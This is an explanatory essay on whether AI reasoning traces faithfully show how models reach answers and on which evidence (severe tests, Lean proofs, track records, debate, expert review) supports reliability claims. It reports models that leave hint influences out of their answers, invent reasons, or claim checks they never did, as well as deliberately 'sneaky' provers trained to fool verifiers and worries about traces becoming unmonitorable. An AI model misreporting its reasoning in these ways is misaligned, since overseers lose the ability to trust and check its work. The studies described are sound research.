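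Traces do contain information that final answers lack. In a rougher keyword search, Young found that about 87.5% of traces mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, the figures were 93% and zero. He suggests that models recognise the influence and systematically suppress it in their answers. The keyword search can't establish that, because a trace may contain the word "professor" only because it restates the question, and a short answer has to leave out most of the trace. But the difference is a good reason to read the trace when one is available, because a summary may omit an influence that the trace mentions.

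### Asking the question backwards

People don't usually plant false hints in their questions, so researchers have also looked for unfaithful traces on ordinary ones. One method is to ask a question and its opposite. Asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no 198 times out of 200. In the printed example, its reasoning correctly placed India in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern.

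By the same reasoning, the salt flat is south of the river. But when the researchers asked whether it was, the model answered no 126 times out of 200. The reason given in the printed trace was that places so far apart can't meaningfully be south of one another. Either trace might convince somebody who saw only that one, but neither mentions the order of the two places in the question, which was all that had changed.

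Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, gave 15 models 4,834 such pairs and collected ten answers to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model was at least 50 percentage points more accurate on one version than on the other and its errors matched a general leaning towards yes or no on questions of that type. By this standard, GPT-4o-mini was unfaithful on 13.49% of the pairs, DeepSeek-R1 on 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning on 0.04%, or two pairs.

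Faulty recall can't explain all the unfaithful pairs. In about half of them, the traces cited different facts when the wording changed, such as two release dates for the same film, but kept the same line of argument. In a typical model, however, 18% of the unfaithful pairs had different arguments built on the same facts. The researchers also found signs of the leaning in the models' internal activity before the traces began.

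The test detects only one kind of unfaithfulness, so the low rates for newer models don't mean that more than 99% of their traces are faithful. A model that relied on the same unstated reason in both directions would pass. Arcuschin and colleagues accept that passing is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. They may also have counted some pairs that weren't unfaithful. They estimate that about 2% of their questions were still ambiguous after filtering, and earlier rounds of filtering had already lowered the rates from 3.2–19.6% to 0.04–13.5%.

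A longer trace wasn't always better. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did slightly worse when it could write up to 64,000 tokens of reasoning instead of 1,024. It sometimes declined to answer for lack of information under the smaller limit, but under the larger one it wrote more and invented reasons for a yes or a no.

The reader can try this test by asking a chatbot whether it is safe to take her two medicines together and then, in a new conversation, whether it is dangerous. A chatbot that always answers yes would contradict itself, which it would not do if she only swapped the names of the drugs.

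Arcuschin and colleagues also examined correct answers to very hard competition maths problems. One problem was to find every whole number n for which a certain equation has a solution. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried one set of numbers for n = 2, which failed, and then wrote that a "careful examination" had ruled out every n from 2 upwards. In a separate chat, the same model labelled this step invalid. Answers with steps like this were less common from models trained to write long reasoning.

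The researchers count such traces as unfaithful, but this evidence seems weaker than the evidence from the reversed questions. Students often make a leap in a proof that they would mark as wrong in someone else's. If the model did guess after one failed attempt, its trace recorded the process fairly accurately despite the bad mathematics, except for the claim about a careful examination.

### Changing the steps

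Researchers can also interfere with the trace and see whether the answer changes. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, did this with a large model of the time on eight multiple-choice tests. Removing the trace changed more than 60% of the model's answers to algebra word problems, but less than 10% of its answers on three fairly easy science tests.

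Accuracy in algebra was 28% without the trace and 43% with it, while accuracy on the easiest science questions was 96% either way. Replacing the trace with rows of dots gave no improvement over leaving it out, and rewording it made little difference. The benefit therefore seems to have come from the trace's content rather than from extra computing time or a code hidden in the wording.

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) changed one step in written reasoning that had led to a correct answer, deleted everything after that step and had the model continue. Their main model was Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model. The changed step led to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time on school arithmetic, 22.3% on exam questions from many subjects and 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning problems. The model's ordinary accuracy fell in the same order, from 86.5% to 57.9%.

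The three tests differed in the type of alteration as well as in difficulty, since Jia and Mu had altered numbers in the arithmetic test and statements in the other two. They therefore also altered numbers in some harder arithmetic problems, and 64.5% of the answers were wrong. So the answer seems to depend more on the trace when the model finds the problem harder. A model trained to write long reasoning followed the false steps less often, and its dependence on the trace increased less with difficulty.

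An explanation can be accurate even if it had no effect on the answer, as when a pharmacist explains an answer they know by heart. So even if the model ignores its own reasoning on easy tasks, as Jia and Mu conclude, they can't infer from this that the trace carries no signal. And a model that notices a false step and corrects it has not ignored its trace. Correcting a false step proved hard to distinguish from ignoring it. The researchers used another language model to sort the cases, and the share it classed as ignoring the false step ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%, depending on its instructions. The counts of wrong answers don't depend on those instructions.

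A trace can also influence an answer without being faithful. In *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, the blogger nostalgebraist describes a naive picture in which the question produces the trace and the trace produces the answer. Suppose this picture is right, and the reader's hope to take both medicines makes the model write a trace full of reasons why they are safe. Deleting the trace would change the answer, but the trace leaves out why the model argued for safety. Jia and Mu say their test doesn't measure whether a trace reflects the computation behind it.

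Other researchers make a model unlearn the knowledge that a step relies on and check whether its answer changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* compares this approach with altering the text of the trace, and finds the two related but not interchangeable. A model trained to do well on one test may therefore not produce traces that are more faithful by the other.

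### Measuring what happened inside

Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation that it carried the 1 didn't match the method of addition Anthropic found inside it. The model produced that explanation when asked, after it had answered, so the example is direct evidence about later explanations but only indirect evidence about reasoning traces, which come before the answer.

The measurement is itself uncertain. In the method described in Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing*, researchers trace the computation in a replacement model, whose parts are easier to interpret and are trained to approximate the original's. The replacement may not match the original on a particular question, but researchers can check by altering the original model, as they did when they suppressed "rabbit" and got "habit". Jia and Mu note that this work is laborious and has been limited to single examples, so it can't yet show how often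 a chatbot's reasoning traces are faithful.

Simpler measurements can cover thousands of cases, but they are easier to misread. Jia and Mu trained a small program to predict from Gemma's internal activity how it would respond to a false step. The program seemed to be right 99.9% of the time, but they found that their labels partly reflected which kind of false step they had inserted. With better labels, its accuracy fell to 75.0%. When they pushed the internal activity in the directions the program had identified, Gemma's behaviour mostly stayed the same, so a pattern that predicts a model's behaviour doesn't necessarily cause it.

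### When the steps are part of the work

The best argument for treating a trace as evidence of the process is that the trace can contain part of the calculation. To produce a token, Gemma-2-9B passes the text so far through each of its 42 layers once. That is a fixed amount of work, so a calculation with enough steps, each depending on the one before, won't fit into a single pass. Suppose a patient has taken thirty doses of a drug at irregular times, and a model has to work out how much remains in her body. It needs the amount after each dose to calculate the amount after the next. If it writes each amount down, it can use what it wrote in the next step.

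In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, accepts that nobody can take everything in a reasoning trace at face value, but thinks traces may still contain enough information for developers to monitor a model. It suggests treating a trace as a scratchpad for tasks that require memory or planning, rather than as the model's account of itself. A scratchpad can be very informative even if it doesn't record every step. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two 2025 studies that found traces tend to be faithful when a model needs them to do a task well.

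Writing out reasoning steps helps models on some tasks. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026), people and models played a game with four buttons. One button showed red 90% of the time and the others 50%. After 2 to 15 presses, the player had to identify the biased button. Extended reasoning reduced eight models' losses from mistakes in drawing a conclusion from the presses they had seen by 10.9 percentage points, but reduced their losses from poor choices of what to press by only 3.0 points.

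In one model, the stage with more written reasoning improved less, so the benefit didn't simply grow with the amount of text. The sample traces also seem to show models weighing the evidence explicitly. This is good evidence that the written reasoning contributes to the answer, but not that any particular trace is complete.

The case for traces depends on several conditions:

- The model has to need the steps. If it answers just as well when it has to reply at once, the trace may have been unnecessary. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* mentions research on "performative" traces, which continue long after the model has settled on its answer.
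- The words have to mean what they appear to mean. Lanham and colleagues' rewording test supports this for one model from 2023, but Palod and colleagues cite research in which traces without any sensible meaning still led to correct answers.
- Developers mustn't have rewarded traces for reading well, because training could then make them more convincing without making them more faithful.
- The reader has to see the trace itself, since a summary may leave out or tidy up exactly the steps that mattered.

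Her question about the two medicines probably doesn't meet the first condition, because the model may recall the answer if the drugs are common. She could learn much more about how the model got its result from a trace for the thirty doses. She could also check the arithmetic in that trace, though not the recalled facts about how fast the body removes the drug.

Arcuschin and colleagues think traces are more useful for discounting a bad answer than for certifying a good one. If the model writes in its trace that neither drug affects bleeding, and the leaflet in one of the boxes contradicts this, the reader has a reason to distrust the answer even if the trace is unfaithful, because the model has at least written something false about her medicines. If she finds no mistakes, the answer could still depend on something missing from the trace.

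### Do people report their reasons any better?

The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson found in 1977 that people also misreport the causes of their judgments. A pharmacist who answers from memory and works out the explanation afterwards may believe that the explanation led him to his answer. This mistake doesn't show that he can't reason or that his advice is usually wrong, and an unfaithful trace doesn't show either of these things about a model.

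In some ways the comparison favours models. A model writes its trace before its answer and can use it to reach that answer, which a person can't do with an explanation given after a decision. On a long calculation, the trace is more like a student's written working than a recollection. Researchers can also run tests on a model that would be impossible with a person, such as asking the same question 200 times without it remembering earlier attempts, or replacing a step partway through the trace and seeing what it writes next.

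However, customers trust pharmacists for their training and accountability, not for how well they describe their own thinking. Evidence that a pharmacist misreports his reasons doesn't change his training or accountability. But a reader who trusts a chatbot only because its reasoning trace looks sensible has no reason left to trust it if the trace turns out to be unfaithful.

### Traces from the newest models

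These experiments mostly used models that are now at least several months old, and often much older. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) gave some reason to expect traces to improve, since it found that models trained to write long reasoning mentioned the cues that influenced them significantly more often than other models did. But according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI considers it important to develop ways of auditing models beyond reading their traces.

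A network's design may also make its traces less informative. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had used looped Transformers, which can pass material through the same layers several times, in Astra. Several safety experts worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about other companies extending the technique until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for keeping traces monitorable.

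Their worry fits the scratchpad argument. A model has to write down intermediate results only when it can't do the whole calculation between one token and the next. If repeated passes let it do more of the calculation internally, it can solve longer problems without writing any of the calculation down, and fewer traces will show how it reached its answer.

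## Evidence that does support a claim of reliability

An unreliable process can easily produce convincing text, and often a convincing reasoning trace too. Evidence supports a claim of reliability when an unreliable process would seldom produce it and a reliable one would produce it much more often. Some kinds of evidence meet this condition, but they don't all support the same conclusion. One may show that a particular answer is correct but reveal almost nothing about the process, while another may show how reliable the process is but reveal little about whether a particular answer is correct.

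### Severe tests

In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018), the philosopher of science Deborah Mayo argues that data support a claim only if the claim has passed a severe test, meaning one that would probably have exposed the claim's flaws if it had any. For example, a silent smoke alarm is good evidence that there is no fire only if the alarm works, because an alarm with a dead battery would be silent either way.

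Checking whether an answer convinces you is not a severe test. In the exam experiment, people accepted about half of the wrong answers regardless of the kind of explanation they saw.

Mayo criticizes Bayesian statistics and doesn't assign probabilities to hypotheses, but her approach and the Bayesian one mostly agree here. A severe test has a high likelihood ratio, because a false claim would rarely pass it and a true one often would. Mayo also insists on knowing how someone obtained a result. Showing only the best of twenty attempts is a much weaker test than making a single attempt, even if the reader sees the same text.

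A test can be good at detecting one kind of failure and useless for detecting another. Asking whether ten dangerous pairs of drugs are safe to combine would expose a chatbot that always answers yes. But if the pairs are well known, the questions wouldn't expose a chatbot that has memorised the famous warnings and guesses about everything else. So a tester has to decide which failure she wants to detect before she picks the questions.

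### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics has the most severe test available. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs in enough detail that a computer can check every step. A checker is sound if it never accepts a proof of a false claim, and complete if every true claim has some proof that it would accept. For a sound checker,

$$P(\text{pass} \mid \text{false}) = 0$$

The likelihood ratio is then infinite, so anyone who sees a proof pass can be certain that the claim is true, however doubtful they were before.

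Once a proof passes the check, it is equally correct whether the model reasoned carefully, adapted an old proof or made thousands of random attempts. Selecting the successful attempt does no harm either, because a proof that passes on the twentieth attempt is as good as one that passes on the first.

The lack of a checked proof is weak evidence against a claim. Usually, the proof is missing because nobody has written it in Lean yet. Kurt Gödel also showed in 1931 that no consistent set of rules of the usual kind can prove every truth of arithmetic, so some true claims will never pass the check.

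A passed check also shows little about how often the model is right. Suppose a model writes 1,000 proofs and Lean rejects 990 of them. The model and Lean together are reliable, since any proof that passes is correct. But someone who used the same model without Lean would get a faulty proof 99% of the time.

Lean could still contain a bug, and an author can leave a gap in a proof with the keyword "sorry", so a reader has to check that the finished proof doesn't depend on one. It's harder to rule out that the formal statement differs from the intended one. Suppose a mathematician wants to prove something about all whole numbers but accidentally restricts the theorem to numbers that are both even and odd. Lean will accept the proof because no such number exists, and the theorem will be true but worthless. Only a person who understands the subject can notice this, although reading a statement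 usually takes far less time than reading its proof.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. About 42% of the main results come with Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Computer scientist Lance Fortnow's *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists many of the results, marks the families that have a Lean proof, and quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues."

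Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 more manuscripts to fix proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Reports differ on who found the sign error. Infobae credits outside experts, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* repeats OpenAI's statement that it discovered the problems in an internal audit.

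A wrong sign looks as plausible as a right one, but Lean would normally reject a proof that contains it. Three withdrawals out of 722 manuscripts don't give an error rate, because mathematicians can't have examined most of the manuscripts closely in so short a time. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of them to be correct or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious. He is mainly concerned about the results that have no Lean proof.

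Reviewers disagreed about the writing. Infobae reports that Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. Hector Pasten, in Chile, thought the ones he looked at cited other authors better. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible and would have thrown it in the bin as a journal editor.

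Rejecting unreadable papers might have been a reasonable policy when people wrote them, since a human author who can't explain a proof often doesn't have one. But if an unreadable paper by a language model has a Lean proof of the right statement, the result is true. A reader who judges a text by how convincing it is can reject correct answers as well as accept wrong ones.

OpenAI also told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. Sutherland advises treating such claims about the process as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can replicate the results. Lean can't verify them because it checks the proof and doesn't record who or what wrote it.

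The published successes also don't show how often the model succeeds. OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results the company judged significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. OpenAI published about nine families for every hundred problems, but a family isn't the same as a problem, and the model may have solved others that OpenAI left out. Sutherland wants the company to publish the problems the model failed to solve. Some mathematicians also suspect that the model chose some of the questions itself, since they doubt that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of them. If so, its successes are weaker evidence of how well it would do on problems that somebody else chooses.

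The same difficulty came up in August, when OpenAI announced ten results and said it had spent less than $2,000 on each. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them. A process that solves one problem in twenty will solve about ten out of two hundred.

An earlier exercise, First Proof, avoided this. It was a set of ten research problems, published in early 2026 by mathematicians who had solved them but not yet released their solutions. OpenAI reports in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that it ran an internal model on all ten. Other people had chosen the problems and fixed their number, so each failure would count as much as each success. But the proofs were in ordinary mathematical prose, and OpenAI acknowledged that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. Ten problems is also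 a small sample. A model that solved five of them might have a true success rate on similar problems anywhere from about 19% to 81%.

### When the written proof and the checked proof differ

In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the problem of whether the equations for fluid motion can break down, and published both a written proof and a Lean version. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that Lean had not checked the written proof.

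One of their small examples shows what can happen. The theorem is that

$$x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 \ge 0 \quad \text{for } x \ge -1$$

A user gave ChatGPT a wrong proof and asked for the same argument in Lean. The proof factored the expression as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$ and claimed that neither factor is negative, but $x-1$ is negative whenever $x$ is less than 1. Instead of translating that argument, ChatGPT found the right factors, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, and wrote a correct proof, which Lean accepted. Someone who saw only that Lean accepted the proof might think the user's argument was sound.

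Bastounis and colleagues found mismatches of this kind in the Navier–Stokes proof. An estimate claimed in the paper needs four more derivatives of a function than it controls, but the closest Lean theorem needs five, so it is weaker. Elsewhere, the Lean version reaches a different bound by a different argument. They claim only that the Lean proof doesn't guarantee that the written proof is right, not that the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

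They also prove that no program could resolve the ambiguities of mathematical prose in every case, and that doing so is harder than predicting whether any given program will stop. This worst-case result doesn't prevent mathematicians from comparing a particular paper with its Lean version line by line, as they did themselves.

The mismatch matters much less to someone who wants to use the theorem than to someone who wants to learn from the proof. Using the theorem requires only that Lean accepted the right statement, but learning from the proof requires sound written reasoning, which needs its own review. Neither the Lean check nor that review shows how the model arrived at the result.

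### Counting correct answers

Most questions have no formal proof, so the best evidence of reliability is usually a track record, the checked results of the same system on earlier questions of the same kind. With the earlier example of a reliable process that is right 95% of the time and an unreliable one that is right 50% of the time, each verified correct answer has a likelihood ratio of 1.9. If ten answers in a row turn out to be correct and the answers are independent, the combined ratio is

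$$1.9^{10} \approx 613$$

Someone who initially gave the process a 10% chance of being reliable would now be about 99% sure that it is. Ten answers that merely convinced her, each with a likelihood ratio of about 1.15, would multiply her odds by only about 4 and raise her confidence to about 30%.

On the same assumptions, an unreliable process would produce ten convincing pages in a row about 1% of the time, and a reliable one about 5% of the time. So a result that an unreliable process rarely produces supports a claim of reliability only if a reliable process produces it much more often.

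The ratio is large partly because the alternative, coin-tossing, is so unreliable. If a process that is right 95% of the time is instead compared with one that is right 85% of the time, ten correct answers multiply the odds in favor of the first by only about 3. Ten questions are enough to rule out coin-tossing, but many more are needed to distinguish an error rate of one in twenty from one of three in twenty.

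A simple rule helps here. If a process has made no errors in n fresh cases, its error rate is probably below 3/n. With 100 cases, the limit is about 3%, because a process that was wrong 3% of the time would get through all 100 without an error only about 5% of the time:

$$0.97^{100} \approx 0.048$$

Ten cases without an error leave room for an error rate of about 26%. The model must not have trained on the cases, and nobody can have picked them after seeing the results. They also have to resemble the questions that matter. If only five of the 100 pairs of drugs were dangerous, a perfect score would still leave room for an error rate of about 45% on dangerous pairs.

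The research organisation Epoch AI publishes FrontierMath, a set of expert-level maths problems whose answers a computer can check. If a model solved 42 out of 43 such problems, that would be strong evidence that it usually finds the right answer to problems of this kind, because a process that only wrote plausible mathematics would fail most of them. One failure in 43 is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 11%, though.

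The answer key has to be right too, and a score for final answers doesn't show that the arguments were sound.

Such a score also covers only mathematics. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads on mathematical tests but not on software engineering, and software is much closer to mathematics than pharmacology is. A track record also applies to only one version of a model, so some of the checking has to be repeated after an update.

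### Changing the question

A correct answer may come from existing work rather than the model's own reasoning. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had found the solutions in existing papers. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed the problems as open, explained that "open" meant only that he didn't know of a solution. The solutions were genuine and finding them was useful, but they were not evidence that GPT-5 could have worked them out.

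Testers can distinguish recall from a general method by changing the problem. If they change only the numbers, a model that has learned the method will still answer correctly, but one that has memorized the original answer will repeat it. If they change the problem so that the familiar method no longer works, a model that only matches problems to methods will also fail.

For *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), researchers made two altered versions of each of 279 difficult competition problems, one that the original method could still solve and one that it couldn't. On the second, harder versions, accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points for OpenAI's o1-mini and about 13 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Some of the errors came from applying the original method even though it no longer worked.

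Those models are well out of date, and a newer one might show no drop. Harder problems could also explain part of the drop, which makes the versions that kept the original method a useful comparison. But both models still solved most of the altered problems, so they can't have been relying only on memorized answers.

Passing a test like this is evidence about the process because it shows that the model succeeds on cases beyond those it may have memorised. It is weaker evidence that the original answer is correct, since that answer could have been correct whether the model reasoned its way to it or recalled it. A model that fails the test may still be reliable on the original questions if it recalls the answers accurately.

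### Arguments from both sides

Being convinced is weak evidence when a reader hears only one side, but it can be stronger when someone argues against the answer. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had two copies of a model argue for opposite answers to questions about a story that the judge couldn't read. The debaters could quote from the story, and the judge could see which quotations were genuine. Human judges picked the right answer 88% of the time with a debate and 60% without one. Weaker language models acting as judges were right 76% of the time with a debate and 48% without one. When the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, the judges became more accurate.

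This looks like the opposite of what Wen's team found, where training on approval made readers worse at spotting errors. The results probably differ because each debater had an opponent who had read the story and could expose a false claim with a genuine quotation. As a result, becoming more persuasive helped the debater defending the true answer more than it helped the opponent.

Later results fit this explanation. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that judges did better with a debate than alone when the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't. Results on other tasks were mixed. When Palod and colleagues gave people arguments for and against an answer but no verified quotations, people were only about 1.4 times as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one.

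Disagreement between answers can also expose mistakes. *Justified or Just Convincing?* tested a method in which a model compares a solution with several alternative solutions to the same problem, then rewrites the explanation to point out where they conflict. This helped raters in every case tested on mathematics, mostly by revealing wrong answers, but gave no consistent benefit on factual questions. When two calculations disagree, at least one is wrong and a rater can look for the error, whereas several answers about a drug may all repeat the same false fact.

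Developers can also include an adversary in training. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI trained a small model, the verifier, to judge solutions to school arithmetic problems. They trained a larger model to act as both a helpful prover, rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and a sneaky prover, rewarded for wrong solutions that the verifier accepted. They kept training the verifier on solutions from both. They wanted a verifier that would accept nearly all of the helpful prover's solutions (completeness) and reject nearly all of the sneaky prover's (soundness).

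As training went on, people with limited time became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions and worse at judging the sneaky one's. The same method produced both kinds of explanation, so an explanation doesn't help a reader who doesn't know which kind it is. The experiment also showed that rewarding only correct answers can make solutions harder to follow, which may partly explain why some of OpenAI's mathematical papers are so hard to read.

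Persuasiveness is evidence of truth when false arguments are harder to make convincing than true ones. This can happen when the model faces an able opponent and the judge has something to check, or when the model is rewarded for correctness as well as approval. These arrangements mainly support the answer under debate. To learn whether the process is reliable, someone would still have to count how often the winning answers are right.

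### Scrutiny by experts

An expert can check things that no computer can, such as whether a research result answers the original question. Suppose an AI system works on two research questions that scientists have studied but not yet published on. It writes working code and submits a finished report on each, but the scientists reject both results.

The scientists are much better placed to notice what is wrong with the code and the reports than an outsider, who might well be convinced by them. Two cases couldn't establish a failure rate, since a process that succeeds half the time would fail twice in a row one time in four. The scientists might also be too attached to their own approach. Even so, their rejection of these two results would be much stronger evidence about them than a stranger's approval.

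The strength of an expert's acceptance as evidence depends on how carefully the expert examined the work. Engadget described OpenAI's mathematical results as confirmed by an advisory group of mathematicians, but International Business Times reported that the group had not endorsed the findings. The group had advised OpenAI on how to release them, which is different from checking hundreds of proofs.

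Outsiders also need access to the work so they can check it. On 26 October, OpenAI said that a model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematical basis of particle physics, rests on a consistent framework. It kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. According to Hindustan Times, the committee wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it. Nobody else can check it for mistakes until then, so the claim has not yet passed a severe test in public.

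Another result announced that day was a claimed disproof of a well-known hypothesis about how fast computers can solve certain problems. OpenAI published the written proof and a Lean version. Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че AI модели са решили трудни задачи в математиката* names three computer scientists who will lead the review. Because Lean has checked the proof, they can concentrate on whether the theorem means what OpenAI says it does.

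### Checking the page about the medicines

The reader with the two medicines could, in principle, use all of these checks, some to evaluate her answer and others to evaluate the chatbot.

| Check | What she or someone else would do | Does it support this answer? | Does it support the process? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal check | Have a program confirm that a drug database lists no interaction between the two | Yes, if the database is accurate and covers her circumstances | No |
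| Track record | Have a pharmacist check 100 fresh answers, many of them about dangerous pairs | Indirectly, through the error rate | Yes, strongly |
| Changed question | Replace one drug with another that a pharmacist knows is dangerous with the first | Only a little, if the answer changes correctly | Yes, but one change is a small sample |
| Opposed arguments | Ask for the best case against taking both, and open the sources on each side | Yes, if she can check what the sources say | Hardly at all |
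| Expert scrutiny | Ask a pharmacist who knows her doses and history | Yes, strongly | Only as one checked case |

A formal check provides weaker support for a claim about drug safety than for one in mathematics. A program can establish with certainty that a database lists no interaction between two medicines, but this doesn't establish that a particular patient can safely take them together tonight. No program can determine that without knowing about her kidneys or a third medicine she forgot to mention. The same problem arises when Lean verifies a theorem stated with the wrong conditions.

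Asking the chatbot to argue the other side is easy and may turn up a risk missing from the first page. But if it produces a frightening case against taking the drugs, she may not be able to judge that case any better than she could the first page. Genuine sources would help her, because she could check each argument's claims against them.

For tonight's decision, she should ask the pharmacist. His answer doesn't depend on whether the chatbot is reliable, and getting it takes one phone call, while testing the chatbot takes a hundred checked cases. If he agrees with the page, she can take the medicines, but under the earlier assumptions her odds that the chatbot is reliable should rise by a factor of at most 1.9. That wouldn't justify skipping the call for her next new prescription.
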